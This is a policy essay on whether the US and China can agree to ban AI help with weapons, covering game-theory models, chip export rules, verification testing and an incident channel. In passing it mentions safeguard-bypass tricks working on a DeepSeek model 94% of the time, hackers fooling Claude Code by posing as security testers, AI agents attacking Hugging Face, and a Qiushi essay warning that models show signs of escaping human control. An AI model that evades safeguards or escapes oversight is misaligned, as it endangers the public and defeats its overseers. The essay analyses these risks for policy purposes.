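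Distrust has not always prevented agreements. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad. The treaty worked because it covered only tests that each side could detect for itself.

In 2015 Obama and Xi promised not to steal business secrets online. The security firm FireEye later found that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in 2014, before the promise. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. So the two governments were willing to make a promise despite their rivalry, but it's unclear how much it changed.

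### A model of the choice

A simple game can show how much trust a ban on terrorist misuse would need. Each country chooses whether to keep or drop its safeguards against terrorist misuse. In each cell of the table below, the first number is a country's own payoff and the second is its rival's. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Rival keeps safeguards | Rival drops safeguards |
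|---|---|---|
| Keep safeguards | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Drop safeguards | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both keep their safeguards, because terrorists then get little help from either country's models. If only one country drops its safeguards, it gains some customers but exposes itself to attacks that its own models made easier, so its payoff is 3. The other country's payoff is 0, because it pays for safeguards and loses customers while terrorists use its rival's models. If both drop their safeguards, neither gains customers from the other and both are in danger.

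Suppose a country thinks its rival will keep its safeguards with probability *p*. If the country keeps its own, it gets 4 when the rival does too and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is 4*p*. If it drops them, it gets 3 when the rival keeps its safeguards and 2 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Keeping them is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means when *p* is at least two thirds.

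Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. Neither country wants to cheat if it is confident enough that the other will comply, so the agreement can work without heavy penalties if it gives both sides that confidence. A joint statement by the two presidents might help, and tests of each other's public models would help more.

The pessimist can reply that governments also care about how they compare with their rivals. The model can include this by subtracting *w* times the rival's payoff from a country's own. The country cares only about its own payoff if *w* is zero, and only about the gap between the two payoffs if *w* is one.

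Suppose the rival is certain to keep its safeguards. A country that also keeps them gets 4 − 4*w*. If it drops them, it gets 3, with nothing subtracted because the rival's payoff is zero. Keeping them is better only if *w* is below one quarter. A government that cares more than this about its relative position would drop its safeguards even if it trusted its rival completely.

Even a smaller concern with relative position makes agreement harder. With both changes in the model, the chance that the rival complies must be at least (2 + *w*) / (3 − 3*w*). This is about 78% when *w* is one tenth, compared with 67% when *w* is zero.

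So the pessimist's case depends heavily on the size of *w*, which probably differs by subject. American controls on chip exports suggest that *w* is well above zero for computing power, because the United States gives up sales to hold back Chinese companies. It may be lower for terrorism. In September 2001, five months after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, China voted for a UN Security Council resolution requiring every state to act against terrorist financing. The rivalry was less intense then, but neither government has since behaved as though it would welcome a terrorist attack on the other.

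The model probably exaggerates the temptation to drop safeguards. Many American companies keep them without knowing what Chinese companies will do, since a company whose chatbot helped cause an epidemic would face ruin. However, the model treats each country as a single decision-maker, when one developer could release a dangerous AI system even if its government wanted to comply.

#### Why the states' own hacking is different

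The incentives are worse for the states' own cyber operations. Suppose each country gets 3 if both refrain from attacking the other's networks and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

| | Rival refrains | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country does better by attacking, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival refrains, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival attacks. Trust doesn't help, because a country certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by attacking. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and here the pessimist's conclusion follows even if neither country cares how it does relative to the other.

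If the countries expect to face the same choice many times, and each would answer an attack by attacking from then on, restraint can become the better option as long as they value each round at least a third as much as the one before. But this requires each country to notice when the other has attacked. An intruder may go unnoticed in a power company's network for years, as American agencies say Volt Typhoon did. By contrast, anyone can test whether a public chatbot helps with weapons by asking it questions.

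### Chips

The largest practical dispute is over computing power. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule to stop this.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule's main changes. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with an American headquarters. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in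 Shenzhen.

The rule's stated purpose, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. That applies to a Chinese company however good its safeguards are, so the rule is not mainly about misuse. Johnson connects it to fears about hacking and biological weapons, and a shortage of chips might delay a dangerous model, but the government would have written a different rule if terrorism were its only concern.

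BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its publication. Bessent therefore runs both the AI talks with China and one of the bodies behind the latest restrictions on Chinese AI. He could keep the two subjects separate or trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

Beijing objected strongly to the rule. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said it goes against "the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Two days later, Xi still met Trump as planned and called for closer coordination on AI risks. The chip dispute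 evidently did not stop the leaders from discussing AI, although it may have made a firmer commitment less likely. If the November round of the official dialogue slipped, the rule may be one reason, but neither government has cited it.

The United States has loosened its chip controls as well as tightened them. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on exports of certain chips to China. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence, but now they would consider each application separately. This suggests that the administration weighs sales and diplomacy against the wish to hold China back.

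Congress is pushing for tougher chip controls. The House has passed a bill to extend them to remote access, and senators want to review licences for advanced chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. Roytburg lists looser controls among Xi's main requests for the September summit. If Xi made them a condition of an agreement on misuse, the agreement would probably fail, so the negotiators were wise to leave chips out of the September talks.

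### Copied models and Chinese models in American companies

The dispute over model copying is about distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but American developers object when a competitor distils their models without permission.

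In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of large-scale distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's outputs. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also argued that copied models may lack the original's safeguards, which would make distillation relevant to misuse. That is plausible, because a developer who wants a model's programming skill has little reason to copy its refusals.

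China's commerce ministry had a point when it complained of double standards in the dispute over Kimi K3. American companies trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without permission, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That record makes the American complaint less persuasive abroad, though it doesn't excuse the use of fraudulent accounts.

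The dispute would make technical cooperation harder. A company that believes Moonshot copies its models will not want to show Moonshot how its filters work. But the two governments could ban AI help with biological weapons without deciding who copied whom, since the ban would apply equally to copied and original models.

Members of Congress are also worried about Chinese models that American companies choose to use. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models. They found that American businesses are adopting them because they are cheap, easy to customise and capable. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure,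 and to build American open models to replace them.

Politicians who hold this view may resist an agreement that makes Chinese models look safe, because it could help Chinese companies sell them. But the report also gives them a reason to want one. If American companies already run Chinese models, better safeguards in those models would protect Americans. Keeping the models out of federal offices would not stop a terrorist from downloading one.

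### Who would make the rules

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A few days later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used nearly the same phrase in a post. But Stan reports that Kratsios also wrote in that post that the United States was "committed to diplomacy and dialogue" on AI. The administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. It seems to object mainly to international bodies with power over American companies, and a promise enforced by each country under its own laws would not create such a body.

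Trump's objection may go further, because he also dislikes strong regulation at home. At APEC on 19 November he said that he would not allow rules meant to "control and suppress" the technology, according to BigGo Finance. The next day he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post about Chinese views of AI risk. A narrow promise about terrorists and weapons would fit both statements quite easily, but a broad licensing system would be hard to reconcile with them.

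China wants international institutions, including one that it set up. The World AI Cooperation Organization began work in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 member countries. Roytburg notes that none is a major Western democracy, and that China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it. The organisation doesn't prevent a separate agreement with Washington, since China agreed to the incident channel without involving either it or the UN.

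China and its partners also accuse the United States of using safety as a pretext for denying others technology. Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Guo similarly complained that the United States had overstretched the concept of national security with the November chip rule.

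The charge is partly fair for chips, since the rule openly aims to slow Chinese developers. It does not fit a ban on AI help with weapons, which would take no chip, model or customer away from China. But the two could become connected if a Chinese model failed an American safety test and Washington used the result to justify new sanctions. Chinese companies would then have good reason to avoid the next test. Beijing would probably want some assurance against such use before it agreed to share any results.

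### The case for cooperating during the race

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Christina Knight and Scott Singer (2026) argue that the two countries should cooperate on AI safety while they compete, because neither benefits from a race in which a model from either could cause a catastrophe anywhere. They cite American government tests in which common tricks for getting around safeguards worked on a DeepSeek model 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. The DeepSeek model dates from 2025, so the gap may have changed, but the result explains why Washington might want to help a competitor improve its safeguards.

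One proposed answer to the fear of losing the lead is to share methods and keep findings secret. For example, the two countries could discuss how to run a safe laboratory trial that measures whether AI helps people make something dangerous, but not disclose which prompts got the model to help. They could also compare the filters that surround a model without revealing how they built the model. This would reduce what each country gives up by cooperating, though methods and findings may be hard to separate in practice, since a filter's design can reveal which attacks its makers fear.

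Knight and Singer compare AI with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete but follow shared safety standards. The comparison is a little too encouraging, because passengers avoid an airline whose planes crash, while the victims of a biological attack would not have chosen the model that made it possible. Their other example, gene editing, is closer. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him and tightened its rules. Beijing was willing to move towards foreign standards when a scandal embarrassed it, but the episode involved one scientist and no important industry.

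They also attribute the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks partly to who attended. The Americans sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who were more interested in politics and chip controls. That would be easier to fix than rivalry, but China presumably chose its delegation to suit its priorities, so the two explanations overlap.

Chinese concern about AI has become harder to dismiss since then. On 16 November 2026, the same day as the chip rule, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid self-improvement) and could even threaten human survival. It also reports that criminals used AI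 in automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities in 2026, but it doesn't name the cities.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs. jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The essay does not call for a slowdown. Still, a party journal has little reason to alarm its domestic readers about human extinction if its only aim is to impress foreigners. Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of these dangers by September, as The Straits Times (2026) reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

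The essay is less helpful on what to do next. It blames "certain countries" for damaging trust through export controls and exclusive clubs, and says this has held back joint risk assessment and limits on military AI. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and moving to harder ones as trust grows. This would postpone the kind of agreement Knight and Singer want. But disease monitoring could be a useful compromise, because a system that detects natural outbreaks early can also detect deliberate ones.

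Each side also uses AI accidents to criticise the other. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *Who Will Take the Blame if AI Slips Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), blamed the incident on America's market-driven approach and the little attention it pays to safety. A government that expects this kind of criticism may hesitate to report its next accident.

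Bessent holds that the two countries can treat shared dangers separately from their competition. In his speech on 10 November he said they would have to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". He also warned against illusions about their differences, and described the American aim in trade as "to de-risk, not to decouple", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026). The chip rule that followed six days later was consistent with what he had said, since he had never promised to stop competing. But China said the rule broke the spirit of the leaders' understandings, so Beijing does not fully accept the separation.

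Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he considers modest but vital. This approach suits rivals because each country can make its own models safer for its own reasons and needs little from the other. Its weakness is that neither country can protect itself from models the other fails to make safe.

### Whether the talks would help Beijing

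Some critics think Washington should not seek such cooperation at all. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that the United States should try to win its competition with China rather than manage it. They said the Biden administration's efforts to manage it put process ahead of results and encouraged complacency. They were writing about the whole relationship, but their argument applies easily to AI. Beijing could use a long series of meetings to look responsible, learn what the Americans know and delay new restrictions.

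Some evidence supports the worry about delay. Singapore-based Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Bessent said in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to it. Trump then suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News. The relationship at stake was mainly about trade, but an AI agreement would give a future president one more thing to protect.

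Another objection is technical. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that much of the technology for making AI safer can also make it more capable. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and it then made chatbots useful enough to sell. An American expert who taught Chinese engineers a better way to control a model might therefore also be helping them build a better product.

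But RAND also gives a reason to start talking. During the Cold War, the United States was willing to share ideas about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Sharing worked with the Soviet Union, partly because the two countries already had a history of contact on such matters. With China and Pakistan, the lack of earlier contact hindered sharing, even though the circumstances were otherwise favourable. If Washington waits until it urgently needs to share a safeguard with Beijing, it may not have the contacts to do so.

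Jeannette Chu, the former diplomat quoted by Chow, makes a more self-interested argument in reply, that talks let Americans learn about China's AI. This is true, but Chinese officials also learn from the talks, and they will say less if they think the Americans have come to look for weaknesses. Her argument supports holding talks more than reaching an agreement.

A narrow ban on misuse would give Beijing very little. Chinese developers already know that their models should refuse to help with biological weapons, so the United States would not have to reveal any secrets. The talks have not prevented new restrictions either, such as the November chip rule. If China signed the ban and then ignored it, the United States would be about as safe as it is now, because American companies would have kept most of their safeguards anyway. The main danger would be that officials might take China's signature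 as proof of compliance and stop testing Chinese models.

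## What an agreement would say and how it would be checked

The two presidents could adopt a narrow ban on AI help with weapons through anything from a pair of similar speeches to a treaty. The form would determine who had to obey the ban and what happened to a government that broke it. In any form, promises about public models would be easier to check than promises about what companies and armies do in private.

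### Forms of agreement

The loosest form of agreement is a pair of separate, matching statements. Trump could announce that American companies must not let their models help anyone make a biological weapon, and Xi could announce the same for Chinese companies a day later. Neither would have any obligation to the other. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was closer to this than it appears. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Biden and Xi negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each side already had its own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

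A joint political commitment is a published agreement between two governments. It has no legal force, but if one government breaks it, the other has a grievance that third countries can recognise. Under shared technical practice, testers and engineers in both countries work the same way, for example by using the same form to report an incident. A treaty creates duties under international law, and each state then has to pass whatever domestic laws it needs to make companies comply.

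The table applies each form to AI help with biological weapons.

| Form | Whom it binds | What it forbids | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching statements | Each government, by its own word | Whatever each government chose to name | Embarrassment |
| Joint political commitment | Both governments politically, and companies only if their government makes them obey | The act in the agreed sentence | Public accusations, sanctions, or an end to the other side's restraint |
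| Shared technical practice | Nobody, though testers and companies may adopt it | Nothing | The other side stops sharing |
| Treaty | Both states legally, and companies through domestic law | The acts that the text defines | A legal complaint, suspension or withdrawal |

A treaty is the least likely of these. It would normally need the consent of two thirds of the US Senate, and Trump opposes global rules on AI. China prefers to work through the UN, though Guo Jiakun said in September that it was willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). A treaty would not necessarily be easier to check, since the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors.

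A joint political commitment could be one sentence long. For example, the two governments could promise to require developers on their territory to stop their AI systems from giving anyone substantial help in making biological or chemical weapons. The word "anyone" would avoid an argument over who is a terrorist. "Substantial" would let the systems keep explaining textbook biology, though lawyers could disagree about what counts as substantial help. Trump would probably object most to "require", because it implies a new law or order. "Expect" would be easier for him to accept but would commit him to much less.

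### Accepting the same rule for different reasons

Governments with such different values could still agree on that sentence. In a 1995 article, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases in which people accept the same result or rule without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it. One of his examples is a law protecting endangered species, which people can support because they think humans have duties to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because they hope a rare plant will yield a medicine.

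Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people agree on an abstract principle but not on what it means in particular cases. The drafters of a constitution may all endorse freedom of speech but disagree about whether it protects pornography. China and the United States often reach agreements of this kind. In May 2026 both governments endorsed a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu compares the two governments' readouts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, concludes that the governments meant different things by the phrase, and calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Xi's formula that AI must always remain under human control is similar, because hardly anyone objects to it and it settles very few cases.

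A ban on AI help with weapons looks more like the law on endangered species, because the two governments can support it without accepting each other's reasons. Washington mainly wants to protect Americans from terrorists. Beijing wants similar protection, but also cares about social order and about looking responsible to developing countries. Both want a chatbot to refuse if an anonymous user asks how to make a virus spread more easily between people.

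The reasons for the ban start to matter in harder cases, such as when a Chinese developer wants to publish the weights of a model that would seriously help a weapon-maker once its safeguards were removed. The developer should keep the weights private if the ban is meant to stop terrorists anywhere, but if it is meant to keep order inside China, Beijing could allow publication and police the model's use at home. An agreement that did not state its purpose would not settle this case, so the negotiators would have to address open-weight models explicitly or accept that the ban might not cover them.

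A government that accepts a rule for its own reasons may drop it when those reasons change. This risk is probably small for a rule against AI helping people make weapons, since neither government is likely to want strangers to have nerve gas. The risk was larger for Obama and Xi's 2015 promise not to steal business secrets.

### The 2015 promise on trade secrets

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and Beijing suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in protest. In April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions on foreign hackers. By late summer, American newspapers reported that his officials had prepared sanctions against Chinese companies and might announce them around the time of Xi's state visit. Xi sent the Communist Party's security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks, and the two sides agreed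 on a text.

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". That last phrase excluded ordinary spying, which neither country wanted to give up. Hackers whom American officials linked to China had recently stolen the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the US government, and the promise would not have covered that theft.

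Obama and Xi also agreed that their governments would respond promptly to each other's requests for help with cybercrime. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well this was working, and a hotline would handle requests that stalled. The agreement provided for no inspectors and set no penalties. Obama said the question was whether actions would follow the words, and he kept the threat of sanctions. Xi made a similar promise to Britain in October, and the G20 leaders endorsed the same principle in November.

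The early evidence was mixed. In October 2015 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to China had tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies since the announcement, starting the day after it. In June 2016 another American firm, FireEye, published a study of 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye had recorded 262 successful break-ins by these groups since 2013, and the rate had fallen by roughly 90% in two years.

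The fall began in the middle of 2014, over a year before the promise but just after the charges against the five officers, so American pressure may explain the timing. Xi was also reorganising the army and punishing corruption, which probably stopped some military hackers from stealing for private customers. The work may also have passed to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, whose hackers were better at avoiding notice. In that case, the number of break-ins FireEye detected would have fallen by more than the true number.

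These explanations are compatible, and the published figures can't distinguish between them. If the promise itself had changed China's behaviour, commercial theft should have fallen after September 2015 while other spying continued. But FireEye counted break-ins, and an investigator who finds an intruder in an engineering company's network often can't tell whether the designs will go to a competitor or an army.

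In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the NSA, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two men it linked to the Ministry of State Security with hacking dozens of companies, and the deputy attorney general said their campaign violated the 2015 promise. China called the charges fabricated. The United States responded to Chinese hacking with prosecutions and sanctions, and cited it as one reason for its 2018 tariffs. It could have done all of this without the 2015 promise. But the promise did give other countries a standard to cite, and Britain accused China of breaking a similar promise that Xi had made to it.

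The 2015 episode suggests that a joint political commitment can accompany better behaviour for a few years, particularly when one side has a credible threat and the other has its own reasons to comply. A ban on AI help with weapons should be easier to keep, because Chinese companies could profit from stolen designs but neither country would gain from a terrorist's virus. It should also be easier to check, because testers can read a model's answers, while checking the 2015 promise required knowing why a hacker stole a file.

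### What outsiders can check

Verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, would work well for some promises and hardly at all for others.

| Promise | Can the other government check it? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot on public sale refuses to help with weapons | Yes, by asking it through ordinary accounts |
| A published open-weight model has safeguards that are hard to remove | Yes, by downloading the model and trying to remove them |
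| A developer tested its model for dangerous abilities before release | Partly, if the developer publishes enough for others to repeat the tests |
| A company's unreleased model has strong safeguards | No, unless the company lets testers in |
| An army or spy agency does not use AI for a forbidden attack | No, except by spying on it or by tracing an attack afterwards |
| The police act on a report about criminals | Partly, by watching whether the criminals' servers go offline |

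Even the easiest check, sending a model dangerous prompts to see whether it refuses them, cannot rule out a low failure rate. If a model fails on a fraction *f* of such prompts, its chance of refusing all *n* prompts in a test is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% when *f* is greater than about 3/*n*, so after a perfect score the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above that level. The specialists who worked with SecureBio agreed on 249 biology prompts that every model should refuse. A model that refused all 249 could still fail on about 1.2% of similar prompts.

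A persistent user could exploit even a small failure rate. If each prompt has a 1% chance of getting a dangerous answer and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 prompts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a company that notices the pattern can close the account. But an attacker also chooses prompts that are more likely to work than a tester's average prompt. Good testers therefore try to break the safeguards as an attacker would, and they have to repeat the tests whenever the company changes the model.

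The two governments would also need to decide who writes the test questions. If both know them in advance, a developer can train its model to refuse those questions and little else. If each keeps its own questions secret, either can reject the other's results as rigged. They could agree on the method and scoring, then each write half the questions and reveal them only after the test.

Outsiders cannot run such a test on a model that a company has not released. The company may use that model internally for months, during which an employee or thief could misuse it. State use is even harder to check, because a government that let foreigners examine its military models would reveal what its forces can do. An agreement limited to private misuse would not need such inspections, but it would leave each government free to use AI in the ways the other fears most.

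### What rivals can safely share

If the two countries worked on tests together, each would worry about what the other was learning. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four dangers. Joint safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways. It could help a rival catch up, or reveal secrets about other sensitive technology. It could also let one side do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in software both would use.

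They then compared four kinds of cooperation and judged that rivals could more easily research verification methods and write shared protocols than build shared infrastructure or evaluate models together.

Protocols are relatively safe because they mostly put into writing what both sides already know. A common definition of an AI incident, for example, would not teach anyone to build a better model. The main danger is that a government or company will shape the standard to suit its own industry. Verification research is also fairly safe when its purpose is to confirm a claim a developer has already made, such as which data it used to train a model. A reliable way to check training data would be useful because China's guidance advises developers to leave out sensitive weapons data, and outsiders currently cannot verify whether they do.

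Verification can still leak information. An inspector who visits a data centre to count its chips will also see the locks and cameras. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photographed each other's territory from the air using certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so they could see tanks but not read documents. They also suggest developing verification software in public and paying people to find flaws in it, which would make a backdoor harder to hide.

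Shared infrastructure is riskier because computing power provided for safety experiments can also train other models. Evaluations for biological and nuclear dangers involve knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and a study of how AI might attack a power grid would need details of the grid. The tests that matter most to an agreement on misuse are therefore among the hardest to share.

These ratings are based on argument rather than experiment. Bucknall and colleagues also did not compare the benefits of each kind of cooperation, so an exchange they consider safe might achieve little. Starting with verification research does have a good precedent. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1974 the two countries had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but they had not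 ratified it, partly because of doubts about how to check it. They ratified it in 1990.

### A modest exchange or a firm promise

MacCarthy and Schonander want to limit the official dialogue to exchanges about technical practice. In their proposal, which Brookings published in July 2026, specialists from government agencies in both countries would meet often and describe how they test models and reduce particular dangers. The short list of dangers covers hacking, weapons, and unreliable answers or code that could cause a catastrophe in critical infrastructure. Neither side would act in exchange for concessions from the other. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action and say the parties should not aim for a treaty "or even shared norms".

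MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep several subjects out of the talks. Export controls and Chinese access to American models are too contentious, and pressure on China to give up open models would look like an attempt to hold back its industry. The two sides could still discuss how to make open models safer, which MacCarthy and Schonander describe as an unsolved technical problem. They want senior officials to attend alongside experts, to avoid repeating the mismatch at Geneva.

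This proposal is attractive because it needs little trust. If nobody is bargaining, neither side can hold back safety information to get chips or lower tariffs. The proposal is also close to what the American government later said it wanted. In his November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

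Others wanted the talks to go further. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wrote that the talks should aim for safety agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", with modest limits on American AI too. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thought the dialogue could set up a "crisis management mechanism" and define red lines on AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity and other subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander considered both ideas too ambitious for the next phase of the talks. But two months later the governments agreed to an incident channel, which is at least part of what Triolo suggested, so the July view of what was realistic may already be out of date.

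There is a good argument for agreeing on a published rule as well as exchanging information. With an exchange alone, a Chinese developer could learn how American companies filter biology questions, decide not to filter them, and break no promise. A published rule would give the other government something specific to test and officials at home a reason to act against a careless company. It might also make each side more confident that the other will keep its safeguards.

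The two sides could spend years arguing over the wording, or an accusation of cheating could end the technical meetings as well. Keeping the agreement separate from the meetings would reduce these risks. The presidents could announce one sentence on weapons help, and the specialists could continue to meet whether or not it was working. MacCarthy and Schonander might not object much, because they accept that the talks could produce "mutual understandings" short of formal commitments and offer the 2024 nuclear statement as a model.

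### The incident channel

The incident channel is the only practical mechanism the two governments have agreed on. Each announced it in a single sentence, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither sentence defines an incident, and EconoTimes notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

#### What counts as an incident

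Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, propose a definition of an AI incident in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They define it as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for "an urgent large-scale response". Because this covers misuse as well as accidents, the two governments could contact each other without first working out which had happened.

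The threshold may be too high. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 endangered nobody's life and may not have called for a large-scale response, but each government would want to hear about an event like it. A much lower threshold would produce so many notices that officials would stop reading them. Elmgren and Koh would address this by also using the channel for routine exchanges, so that the people at each end stay in practice.

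The warnings would exclude attacks that are clearly the work of a state. That is sensible, because neither government will use an official line to admit to hacking. But in the first few hours, when a warning is most useful, officials often don't know whether an attacker works for a state.

#### Who answers

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end with technical help from CAISI, and China's foreign ministry could run the Chinese end with the CAC. They prefer civilian agencies because military lines are more likely to go dead in a political crisis. But American companies might be wary of the CAC because it is also China's internet censor.

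The September talks suggest different hosts. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Trade negotiators may be able to set up a channel, but they are not the right people to read urgent technical warnings at any hour.

Neither government has an obvious replacement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that several American bodies are competing to lead on evaluating models, and that in China the CAC, the police, the spy ministry, the army and others all have a stake. Xiao adds that most of the experts work in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to handle a crisis. She recommends starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building something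 more formal later.

#### What happens after an alert

A hotline helps only if both sides use it. Elmgren and Koh note that China did not answer American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after the collision near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the military's Defense Telephone Link need 48 hours' notice, and China left the link dormant when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

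In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and an understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes addressing this through a standing body that would agree on definitions and notification procedures in advance and review each incident afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces have discussed safety at sea and in the air since 1998. That agreement has lasted, but three years after it began, US and Chinese military planes collided near Hainan and calls went unanswered. Regular meetings probably do more to help officials learn from an incident than to help leaders handle one as it happens.

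### An attack on hospitals in both countries

An invented case shows how the channel might work. An American AI company notices that several customers are using its model to write ransomware and search hospital networks for weaknesses. It learns from its records that the customers have already locked the files of one hospital in Ohio and another in Sichuan, and have a list of twelve more in the two countries.

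The company can see this only because the model runs on its own servers. If the gang had downloaded an open-weight model, no developer would have seen its requests, and the first warning would have come from the hospitals. The gang might also have fooled the company by posing as security testers, as the hackers who used Claude Code did in 2025.

The company closes the accounts and has to decide whom to tell. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since passed a reporting law aimed at catastrophes, which might not cover this attack. A company worried about lawsuits could wait for its lawyers' advice, but this one calls the FBI within an hour.

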